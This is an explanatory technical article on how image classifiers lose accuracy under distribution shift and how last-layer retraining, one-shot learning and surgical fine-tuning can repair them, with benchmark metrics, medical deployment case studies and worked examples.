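# One-shot learning and last-layer retraining under distribution shift: how well neural networks adapt to distorted and unfamiliar inputs

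## What a shift in the inputs is and what the two methods change

A neural network classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the numbers in this function, called parameters, so that it gives the right class on a large collection of labelled examples. A well-trained classifier stays accurate on new inputs that resemble those examples. Its accuracy often falls when the inputs stop resembling them, for example because a lens is dirty or a hospital has bought a different scanner. Researchers call this change in the inputs a distribution shift.

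The obvious remedy is to retrain the whole network on fresh data, which takes many labels and a lot of computing. Two other methods need less of both and leave most of the network unchanged. One-shot learning uses a single labelled example of each class. Last-layer retraining replaces only the final layer with one fitted to chosen data.

### A classifier in two parts

A long stack of layers turns the input x into a vector of d numbers, r(x), called its features. One linear map then turns the features into a score for each class:

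f(x) = W r(x) + b

The notation follows *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025). The stack of layers is called the feature extractor, and the linear map is called the last layer, or head. With K classes, W has K rows and d columns, and b is a list of K constants. The score for class c is w_c · r(x) + b_c, where w_c is row c of W, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Each entry of W is therefore the weight of one feature for or against one class.

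The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)), and the cross-entropy loss on an example with correct class y is −log p_y. Ordinary training lowers this loss by adjusting W, b and the extractor's parameters together, as Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) describe in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. If the finished classifier has a fault, it is therefore hard to tell whether the features lack the necessary information or the features are fine and the weights on them are wrong. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) ask this question in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, and the case for last-layer retraining depends largely on the answer.

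The head is much smaller than the extractor. In ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 final features, a head for two classes has 2 × 2,048 + 2 = 4,098 parameters, while the extractor has more than 20 million. The head is also easy to fit. With the features fixed, minimising cross-entropy over W and b is a convex problem (Alain and Bengio, 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*), so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

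### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the expected loss of a classifier on each as

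L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_id

L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_ood

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are error rates. The distributions are over pairs of input and label, so a set of ordinary photographs can be OOD because the labels relate to the pictures differently than before.

"Training data" here means the data for the task. Many image classifiers start from an extractor already trained on a large general collection, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and that collection may well include inputs like the OOD ones. Kumar and colleagues include this in their theory. So an image can be OOD for the task even though the extractor was trained on similar images, which is about the best situation for leaving the extractor unchanged.

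### Four kinds of shift

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts shifts into input-level, feature-level and output-level. These correspond roughly to distorted inputs, unfamiliar members of known classes, and a changed relation between a feature and the label. The scheme does not cover new classes.

A corruption, such as noise, blur or altered brightness, distorts the input but leaves the correct label unchanged, so a blurred photograph of a frog is still labeled "frog". CIFAR-10-C, a common test set for corruptions, applies them at five strengths to the images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

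Inputs can shift without being distorted, when the test data contain unfamiliar members of known classes. *BREEDS* (2020) builds tests of this kind from ImageNet by giving the training and test data the same classes but different subpopulations of each. In Entity-30, one of the resulting benchmarks, both sets include the class "vegetables", but the test set contains different kinds of vegetables from the training set.

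The relation between a feature and the label can change even when every image is clear and every subclass is familiar. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard example, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear over water and most landbirds over land, but this link is absent at test time. The bird is the core feature because it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature because it is only correlated with the label in the training data.

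This kind of shift needs its own vocabulary. A group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. Their sizes in the training data are very unequal:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Some papers list these counts in a different order. The smallest group is waterbirds on land.) Consider a rule that ignores the bird and reads off the background. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and every image in two of the four groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this almost completely. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

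WGA(f) = min over groups g of accuracy(f on g)

For the background rule, worst-group accuracy is zero. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy, which is often but not always the smallest group in the training data. Besides measuring fairness, worst-group accuracy gives a lower bound on accuracy when the group proportions change. Sagawa and colleagues treat the possible test distributions as all mixtures of the same groups in new proportions. Accuracy on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy. This bound holds only if the groups themselves stay the same, so it no longer applies if the bird images are blurred.

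The remaining kind of shift introduces new classes. Suppose a network can name 200 bird species and someone shows it a 201st. W has no row for that species, so the network always picks one of the old 200, which is wrong however good the features are.

Real shifts are seldom purely one kind or the other. Lee and colleagues say that tissue images from different hospitals are closer to the distorted inputs, because the lighting differs, and that satellite images from different regions are closer to the unfamiliar members, because buildings differ in shape and spacing.

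### What each method changes

Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor, so each image's features stay the same, and refits only the last layer's weights W and bias b. It finds the values that minimise the average loss on a chosen set of labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discard the old head and fit a new one from scratch.

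Some papers call last-layer retraining linear probing. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features from any layer of a network. Alain and Bengio introduced probes to measure how well a linear classifier could separate the classes at each layer without changing the network. Fitting a probe to the final features is the same computation as retraining the last layer, and the two differ in whether the result is then used to classify inputs. The usual alternative is full fine-tuning, which continues training every layer on the new data.

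Unlike "last-layer retraining", the term "one-shot learning" specifies how much data is used but not which parameters change. A shot is one labelled example per class, so five shots with ten classes means fifty examples. One-shot learning uses a single example of each class, and the term is applied to two different tasks.

One is adding a class. The frozen extractor computes a feature vector from the single labelled example of the new species, and this vector supplies a new row of W. In the simplest case, the row is the class's prototype, the average feature vector of its labelled examples, which with one example is just that example's vector. The old rows and scores stay the same, but predictions for images of old species can still change, because the new class may score higher than the correct one.

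The other task is adapting known classes to new conditions. Here W keeps its shape. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 under a new kind of blur, one shot means ten labelled blurred images. Refitting the head on those ten images is both one-shot learning and last-layer retraining. One can also use them to retrain other layers, as Lee and colleagues do, because there is evidence that different shifts damage different parts of the network.

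Two labelled images cannot determine the head's 4,098 parameters, because countless heads classify both correctly. How the head classifies every other image therefore depends more on the fitting rule (the penalty, the starting point or the use of prototypes) than on the labels.

### Where the data for a new last layer come from

A paper's claim that last-layer retraining works or fails means little unless the reader knows which data was used to train the new head. That data can come from three sources, and papers use the same name for the method in each case.

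Labelled OOD data come from the new conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues refit the head on examples from both the training domains and the test domain, then test it on separate images. They call this "cheating" because their field, domain generalisation, assumes that no data from the test domain are available in advance. But it is legitimate for someone who can label a batch of images from a camera already in use. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026), on recognising human activities from radar, evaluates frozen encoders this way after changes of age group, sensor orientation and dataset, with different people in the fitting and test data.

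Held-out ID data come from the same conditions as the training data, but the extractor never trained on them. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) split a training set in two at random. They train the network on one part and refit the head on the other, sampling the classes equally often. Waterbirds on land are as rare in the second part as in the first.

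Kang and colleagues refit the head on the extractor's original training data, but change the sampling to correct for class imbalance. In one of their datasets, the most common class has 1,280 images and the rarest has 5, so drawing images at random would select the most common class 256 times as often as the rarest. They instead draw each class with equal probability. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) builds on the same approach.

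These sources are harder to separate than the papers' wording suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues take a held-out set and cut every group down to the size of the smallest. Even when the images come from the old conditions, the balanced subset no longer has the old distribution, and Uselis and Oh count it as OOD data. The official Waterbirds validation set is also already shifted, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Held-out data from that set therefore gives a refitted head a good deal of help that a random slice of the training data would not. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, take their held-out Waterbirds images from the training set for their own comparisons and reserve the term last-layer retraining for data that the first stage of training did not use. Uselis and Oh use the term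 more widely, and at one point wrongly describe Kang and colleagues' method as retraining on the target distribution.

The sources report different results, so figures from one are a poor guide to another's. They also define "few-shot" differently. Uselis and Oh use it for any refit on OOD data, including runs with 128 and 1,024 images for each type of corruption and one with 2,000 images for a two-class task, or about 1,000 per class. They use "zero-shot" for a head fitted on ID data only, though they still choose among the candidate heads with labelled OOD data. Kang and colleagues use "few-shot" for a class with fewer than 20 training images. Comparing two papers therefore requires counting the labelled examples per class, including those used to choose settings.

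### The assumption behind both methods

Any repair that freezes the extractor can work only if the frozen features still distinguish the classes, meaning that for some W and b, W r(x) + b gives the correct class the highest score on most of the new inputs.

A toy version of Waterbirds shows when the assumption holds and when it fails. One feature is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If training gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 2, and a positive total means "waterbird", a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 raises its score to 2, which is right, without changing the extractor. But if heavy blur sets the shape feature to 0 for every image, the last layer can separate the birds only by their backgrounds, whatever its weights.

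Alain and Bengio give the general reason, which is that later layers cannot restore information about the label that earlier ones have discarded (the data processing inequality). They add that the information must also be in a usable form. A photograph of a lion printed out as raw computer code contains everything the picture does, but nobody could spot the lion in it. Similarly, a feature vector may contain the answer in a form that no linear rule can extract, and then a new last layer cannot use it.

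Authors state the assumption differently depending on the shift they study. For misleading backgrounds, Hill and colleagues assume that the network has learned both core and spurious features, but that its last layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones. Kumar and colleagues assume that the same features are useful for both ID and OOD data. The assumption is plausible when only the relation between background and label has changed, but it is much less safe under severe distortion. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that final-layer features get worse as the shift grows.

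Adding a class from one example also requires the extractor to separate the new species from the old ones, although it was never trained to do so. The features of other members of the new species must be closer to those of the single example than to those of any existing class.

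## Measuring how much accuracy a shift costs, in tests and in use

A repair is worth attempting only if the shift costs a noticeable amount of accuracy. Finding out takes one classifier and two labelled test sets, one ID and one OOD. The ID examples must have played no part in training or in the choice of settings. The cost of the shift, in percentage points, is

Δ = accuracy on the ID test set − accuracy on the OOD test set

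The ID set has to stay the same throughout. A repair can raise OOD accuracy while lowering ID accuracy, and changing the ID set would hide that loss.

Choosing the OOD set takes more judgement, because it should contain the change that the classifier will actually meet. A program can distort the ID test images, which keeps the objects and labels the same, so the distortion accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. People can also collect and label new images, which is more realistic but introduces unintended differences. Those differences can be large, as ImageNet-V2 shows. It was collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet, so in theory the two test sets should be equally hard. Yet *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image feature extractor from Meta, reports that a linear probe gets 88.4% on ImageNet's validation set and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2. Some of that seven-point gap may come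 from tuning, since the team chose the probe's settings on the validation set.

Both accuracies are estimates, each with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for n test images and a true accuracy of p. At 50% accuracy, 273 images of one class give a margin of about ±6 points at 95% confidence, while 16 such classes pooled give ±1.5. A test set large enough to estimate average accuracy can therefore be far too small to estimate accuracy on each class, which is needed to tell whether the loss falls on every class or mostly on one. Accuracy at each severity is also worth reporting, because someone whose lens is slightly out of focus needs the figure for mild blur, not an average over mild and severe blur.

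### The ImageNet-C corruption test

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard corruption test. It uses software to distort the validation images of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four outdoor effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 distorted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do.

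Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a much older network:

CE_c = (Σ_s E_{s,c}) / (Σ_s E^AlexNet_{s,c})

Here E_{s,c} is the share of wrong answers under corruption c at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE_c. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, and its CE_c ranges from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur (the effect of a frosted window). The 76.7% means that the ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of its answers wrong.

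The mCE has a weakness. A network that is better on clean images will usually make fewer errors on corrupted ones too, even if corruption hurts it just as much. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts the error on clean images first:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E^AlexNet_{s,c} − E^AlexNet_clean)

The two measures can point in opposite directions. In this example the clean error rates are the real ones for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the others are invented:

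| Error rate (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Newer network | 23.9 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |

The newer network's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%, so it looks more robust than AlexNet. But its relative corruption error is 160.5/132.5, or 121%, because corruption adds more to its error than to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. The mCE fell a good deal from AlexNet to ResNet, but judging by the relative mCE, robustness itself had, if anything, declined slightly. Corruption error suits someone choosing between networks who wants few errors, while relative corruption error is closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost to the shift.

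### Newer networks and newer tests

For years the usual point of comparison was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. Kirichenko and colleagues report accuracies for it of 76.0% on ImageNet, 39.8% on ImageNet-C and 23.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. That is a drop of about 36 points on corrupted images and 52 on renditions. The ImageNet-C accuracy corresponds to an error rate of 60.2%, but the same architecture has an mCE of 76.7%, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

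Current extractors do far better. The largest DINOv3 network, frozen and with a last layer fitted to ordinary ImageNet photographs, gets 88.4% on ImageNet, 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 71.3% on sketches. (Accuracy can be higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.) *DINOv3* reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6, far below both the ResNet-50's raw error of 60.2% and its mCE of 76.7%. None of the DINOv3 results involved adapting the last layer to corruptions, renditions or sketches.

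The gains may be weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer OOD for networks trained on huge web collections, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. If they are right, a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how well a network handles distortions that the web does not contain, though the accuracy is just as useful to someone who has to classify blurry photographs.

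Their replacement test, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they consider too artificial to be common even online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, another redraws it in short vertical lines, and another covers it with patches cut from other images, called stickers. The others shift strips of the image sideways, scatter geometric shapes over it, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Like ImageNet-C, the test has five levels of severity. It uses 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

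One large vision transformer gets 99.8% on undistorted images of these classes and 57.3% on LAION-C. The best network that Li and colleagues list gets 67.5% on LAION-C, and a ResNet-50 gets 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, get 54.1% and 50.2%. The researchers also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The average observer got 47.0% and the best got 55.2%, so the best networks do better than people on this test. At the highest severity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the successful networks recognise what is left of the background.

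Averaging over distortions can hide large differences between models. Two of the transformers, BEiT-v2-L and a ViT-B, have almost the same overall score, 47.7% and 47.1%. But under geometric shapes BEiT-v2-L gets 11.8% and the ViT-B gets 42.4%, while under stickers BEiT-v2-L gets 43.8% and the ViT-B gets 17.6%. Averaging over severity also hides large differences. BEiT-v2-L averages 45% on mosaics, but its accuracy is 89.0% at the lowest severity, then 71.9%, 35.8%, 14.3% and 14.7% as severity increases.

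A low score can mean that the distortion destroyed the information or that the network fails to use what is left. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained the large transformer further on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on the most severe vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so nearly all of the necessary information was still in the image. On the most severe mosaics it rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so the rest of the information may be lost or just hard to learn. They meant the retraining as a check on the test and do not recommend it as a repair, partly because the retrained network may rely on spurious features.

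Severity levels are also not comparable across corruptions, because they only rank versions of the same one. The mildest level of one corruption can do more damage than the harshest level of another. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 distorted settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across nine of the models, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from geometric distortions. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the mild distortions lowered accuracy by one point or less, so a single overall average would hide the few that do serious damage.

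Saxena and colleagues also correct for questions that a model can answer without seeing the image. They remove the image, measure accuracy again, and call the difference the visual gain. Dividing the drop Δ by the visual gain gives the share of the image's benefit that the distortion removes. On MMBench, the worst distortion lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 30.2 points, which is 63% of the 48.2 points that the image adds. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, Molmo2-8B loses at most 5.6 points, but that is 76% of the 7.4 points that the image adds.

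Some of the reported drops may come from incorrect labels rather than poor robustness. Inverting the colours lowers the MMBench score by 10.1 points, and turning the picture upside down does more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at full severity. Both changes can alter the right answer to a question about colour or position, while the answer key stays the same. Anyone who generates an OOD test set automatically should check that the labels are still correct.

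Better scores on corruptions do not guarantee better scores on other shifts. *Stranger Things* (2026) compares accuracy on objects in typical surroundings with accuracy on objects without their usual neighbours. With linear probes on frozen feature extractors, the gap is 19.3 points for the first DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for a mid-sized DINOv3, widening as the training sets grew. Fitting the DINOv3 head to images with objects pasted into new scenes cut the gap to 6.0 points. Changing only the last layer therefore removed most of the gap, though the rest may lie in the features themselves.

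### Consistency across repeats and close variants

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model that gets one image right would get a nearly identical one right. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test, ImageNet-P, to measure this. It uses short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. They count how often the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames, whether or not the prediction is correct.

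*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines a stricter version of this question in 18 current general-purpose models. Its 544 test questions are meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change names, word order or layout but keep the skill and difficulty the same. Every model answered every question six times.

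If c_j is the number of correct answers out of six on question j, the strict score for a family is

family pass^4 = Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4), for j = 1 to 4

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the probability that 16 answers, four drawn at random for each question, are all correct. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right. Three questions contribute a factor of 1, and the question with one miss contributes C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15. The family scores one third, although 96% of the answers were correct.

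The five best models get 96% to 98% on a single try and average 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy become large differences on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures, account for a small part of that gap.

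How far the strict score falls depends on how errors are spread across questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its actual strict score is 92.4% because it tends to fail the same few questions on every try. Across all models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model always fails and half from questions it sometimes gets right.

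The variants matter more here than the repeats because each variant is a very small shift in the input. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure have failures on only one question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models fail the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together produce 11. People had checked that variant and found it clear. A test set with only that variant, or only one of the others, would give a badly wrong estimate of the skill.

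These figures do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because people saw each question once and none of the variants. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy.

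About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and by 3.1 on visual ones.

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, so repeating a test adds no information, but testing mildly altered versions of the image does. One measure would be the share of test images that the classifier gets right in every one of several such versions. This is easy to compute because the labels already exist.

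### A sepsis predictor and an eye-screening system

When a model is used in a hospital, nobody controls what changes, and there is often no in-distribution test set from the original site for comparison. A poor result can therefore have several causes besides the shift.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined a sepsis predictor that the software company Epic supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. The predictor is a logistic regression on patient records, not a neural network, but it can lose accuracy at a new site in the same way. They computed its scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.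 At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

The patients and record-keeping in Michigan differed from those at the hospitals where Epic developed the model. The two sets of figures also use different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. Either difference could lower the score, so the gap can't be used to measure the shift without a figure for the original hospitals computed the same way as Michigan's.

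A shift can also reduce how many answers a system gives, rather than how accurate they are. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how 11 clinics in Thailand used a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room that the nurses could darken, and in a bright room the pupil stays small, so less light reaches the camera.

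The lighting did change the inputs, but the size of the loss also depended on the high standard for image quality that the designers had set. A lower standard would have let more photographs through and probably produced more wrong answers. When a system can decline to answer, its accuracy on the images it accepts is hard to interpret without knowing what share of images it accepts.

### Blood cells under different scanners

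Public image collections allow a more controlled comparison, though testing on them is not the same as testing a system in use. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen feature extractors on sorting white blood cells into five types. Some were trained on blood cells, some on tissue samples and some on general images. For each extractor, they fitted a linear classifier to cells from one collection, photographed with a single model of scanner, then applied it unchanged to three collections from other laboratories that used different equipment.

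Their measure is macro-F1. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cells with that predicted label that really belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's cells that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 averages this over the classes with equal weight, so a rare cell type counts as much as a common one. On held-out cells from the source collection, every extractor scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other collections, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. Four of the 15 show the pattern:

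| Extractor | Source | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino (red blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B (general images) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| CLIP-B/16 (general images) | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

The ID scores are so close together that they are almost no help in choosing an extractor. DinoBloom-L ranks first on the source collection but tenth on MLL23, where its macro-F1 is 0.15 lower than RedDino's. On Matek, though, it ranks first again.

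The average hides one failure that would matter a great deal in a laboratory. On MLL23, a classifier on DinoBloom-B, a smaller relative of DinoBloom-L, recognises only 16% of lymphocytes and calls 57% of them neutrophils, another type of white cell. A classifier on DINOv2-B recognises 82% of lymphocytes. The classifiers' confidence gives little warning. Sharma and Tapadiva find that the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy, rises from 0.004 on the source collection to 0.35 on the others. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore risky here, as a later section on checking repairs explains.

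The scanners may not explain all of this, because each collection also has its own laboratory, staining and preparation. Sharma and Tapadiva themselves call the shift only "scanner-associated". The ID scores may also be slightly too high. The researchers lacked consistent patient identifiers and split the source collection by image, so cells from one patient could appear in both the fitting and the test data.

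However, there is good evidence that the equipment, or something closely tied to it, affects the features. A linear classifier given only the frozen features can tell which collection a cell comes from with 99.7% accuracy on average, even when the cell types are equally common in each. The main change that Sharma and Tapadiva could measure is a shift in the average value of each feature. Artificial changes of stain colour barely affect DinoBloom's features and did not reproduce its poor performance on real images from MLL23. A network can therefore pass a corruption test that simulates a shift and still do badly under the real one.

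The mix of classes in the test set also matters, because a balanced set can hide the harm a remedy does at realistic proportions. If the shift moves the average of the features, an obvious remedy is to re-centre the new features on their own average, which needs no labels. This helped when the cell types were equally common, but it lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 with the proportions found in real blood, which contains far more neutrophils than other white cells. Averaging the features within each predicted class, then averaging those results so that every class counts equally, raised the mean score in all 18 tested combinations of collection and class mix, by 0.059 on average.

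The last complication is that the extractor may already have seen images from an "unfamiliar" scanner. DinoBloom was trained on all three of the other collections, but not on the source collection. To test the effect of such exposure, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned DINOv2-S, a general extractor, on labelled cells from Matek. They then fitted a fresh linear classifier to the source collection alone, as before. Macro-F1 rose from 0.497 to 0.778 on Matek, and from 0.614 to 0.761 on MLL23, which was not used in the fine-tuning.

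So about half of the gain on Matek also appeared on a scanner that the extractor had never seen, presumably because it learned something about blood cells in general during fine-tuning. The other half, about 0.13, was specific to Matek. (Elsewhere in the paper the two gains are 0.317 and 0.189, not 0.281 and 0.148, but the difference is still about 0.13.) The specific part was smaller for Raabin, which gained as much from fine-tuning on Matek as from fine-tuning on its own images.

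Sharma and Tapadiva describe the scanner-specific part of the gain as inflated robustness, which is right for predicting performance on a new scanner. But a laboratory that already owns the Matek scanner can count the whole gain as real. It would be misled only if it used the same score to decide whether the classifier is ready for the next scanner it buys.

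## Finding which layers the shift has damaged

A drop in OOD accuracy doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. With labelled OOD images, one can narrow it down by repairing the network in several ways and comparing the results. This takes separate images for fitting, for choosing settings and for testing. The comparison starts with four measurements on the test images:

1. the accuracy of the original network
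2. its accuracy after refitting the last layer
3. the accuracy of a linear probe at each earlier layer
4. the network's accuracy after full fine-tuning

Every repair should use the same fitting images. Otherwise a difference in accuracy may only reflect a difference in the amount of data.

| Result | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the last layer recovers about as much as full fine-tuning | The weights of the last layer | Retrain the last layer |
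| A probe at an earlier layer clearly beats the refitted last layer | Later layers lose or obscure useful information | Classify from the earlier layer, or tune the later ones |
| Full fine-tuning clearly beats every probe | No layer's features contain the answer in a linear form | Tune one block at a time, starting with the first |
| Nothing helps much | The information is gone, or there are too few labels | Collect more labels before deciding |

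These are rules of thumb, because a low score doesn't always mean that information is missing. One of the middle layers of a ResNet-18 built for CIFAR images produces 8,192 features, compared with 512 at the end. A ten-class probe on that middle layer has about 82,000 parameters, and a few hundred images may be too few to fit it. If the probe's accuracy keeps rising as the fitting set grows, the low score is probably due to a shortage of labels. Full fine-tuning can also fail because of poor optimisation, even when the information is present.

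*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) applies this reasoning to networks that approximate physical simulations. Tuning only the normalisation layers and the head, which hold 0.05% of the weights, did no better than training from scratch. In one setting, the error was 0.0602 with this limited tuning and 0.0605 from scratch, while full fine-tuning kept the error below 0.048 in all four settings. The shift had therefore damaged more than the way the network scaled and combined its existing features.

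### Tuning one block at a time

The four measurements can't separate an early fault from a middle one, because probes on early layers usually score poorly even on ID images. Tuning a single block while freezing the rest can. Lee and colleagues call this surgical fine-tuning. For a network with layers 1 to n and parameters θ_1, …, θ_n, they pick a set S of neighbouring layers and solve

minimise the average loss of f(x; θ_1, …, θ_n) on the OOD fitting images, over θ_i for i in S

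All other parameters keep their original values. If S contains only the last layer, this is last-layer retraining that starts from the old head. If S contains every layer, it is full fine-tuning.

The experiments used seven benchmarks and ResNets with three or four blocks and a last layer. In CIFAR-Flip, the images are unchanged but class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, which is correlated with gender.

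| Benchmark | No tuning | All layers | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 (new subclasses) | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 (new subclasses) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
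| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

(Lee and colleagues describe these as average accuracies. The untuned figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced two-class test, so those two rows are probably worst-group accuracies.)

The best block to fine-tune moves from the start of the network to the end as the shift moves from the pixels to the labels. Its advantage over full fine-tuning is only 0.4 points on Living-17, which is within the standard error, but 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip. The fitting sets were small, from 400 images for Waterbirds to 5,000 for ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10-C the first block's advantage shrinks as the number of images grows.

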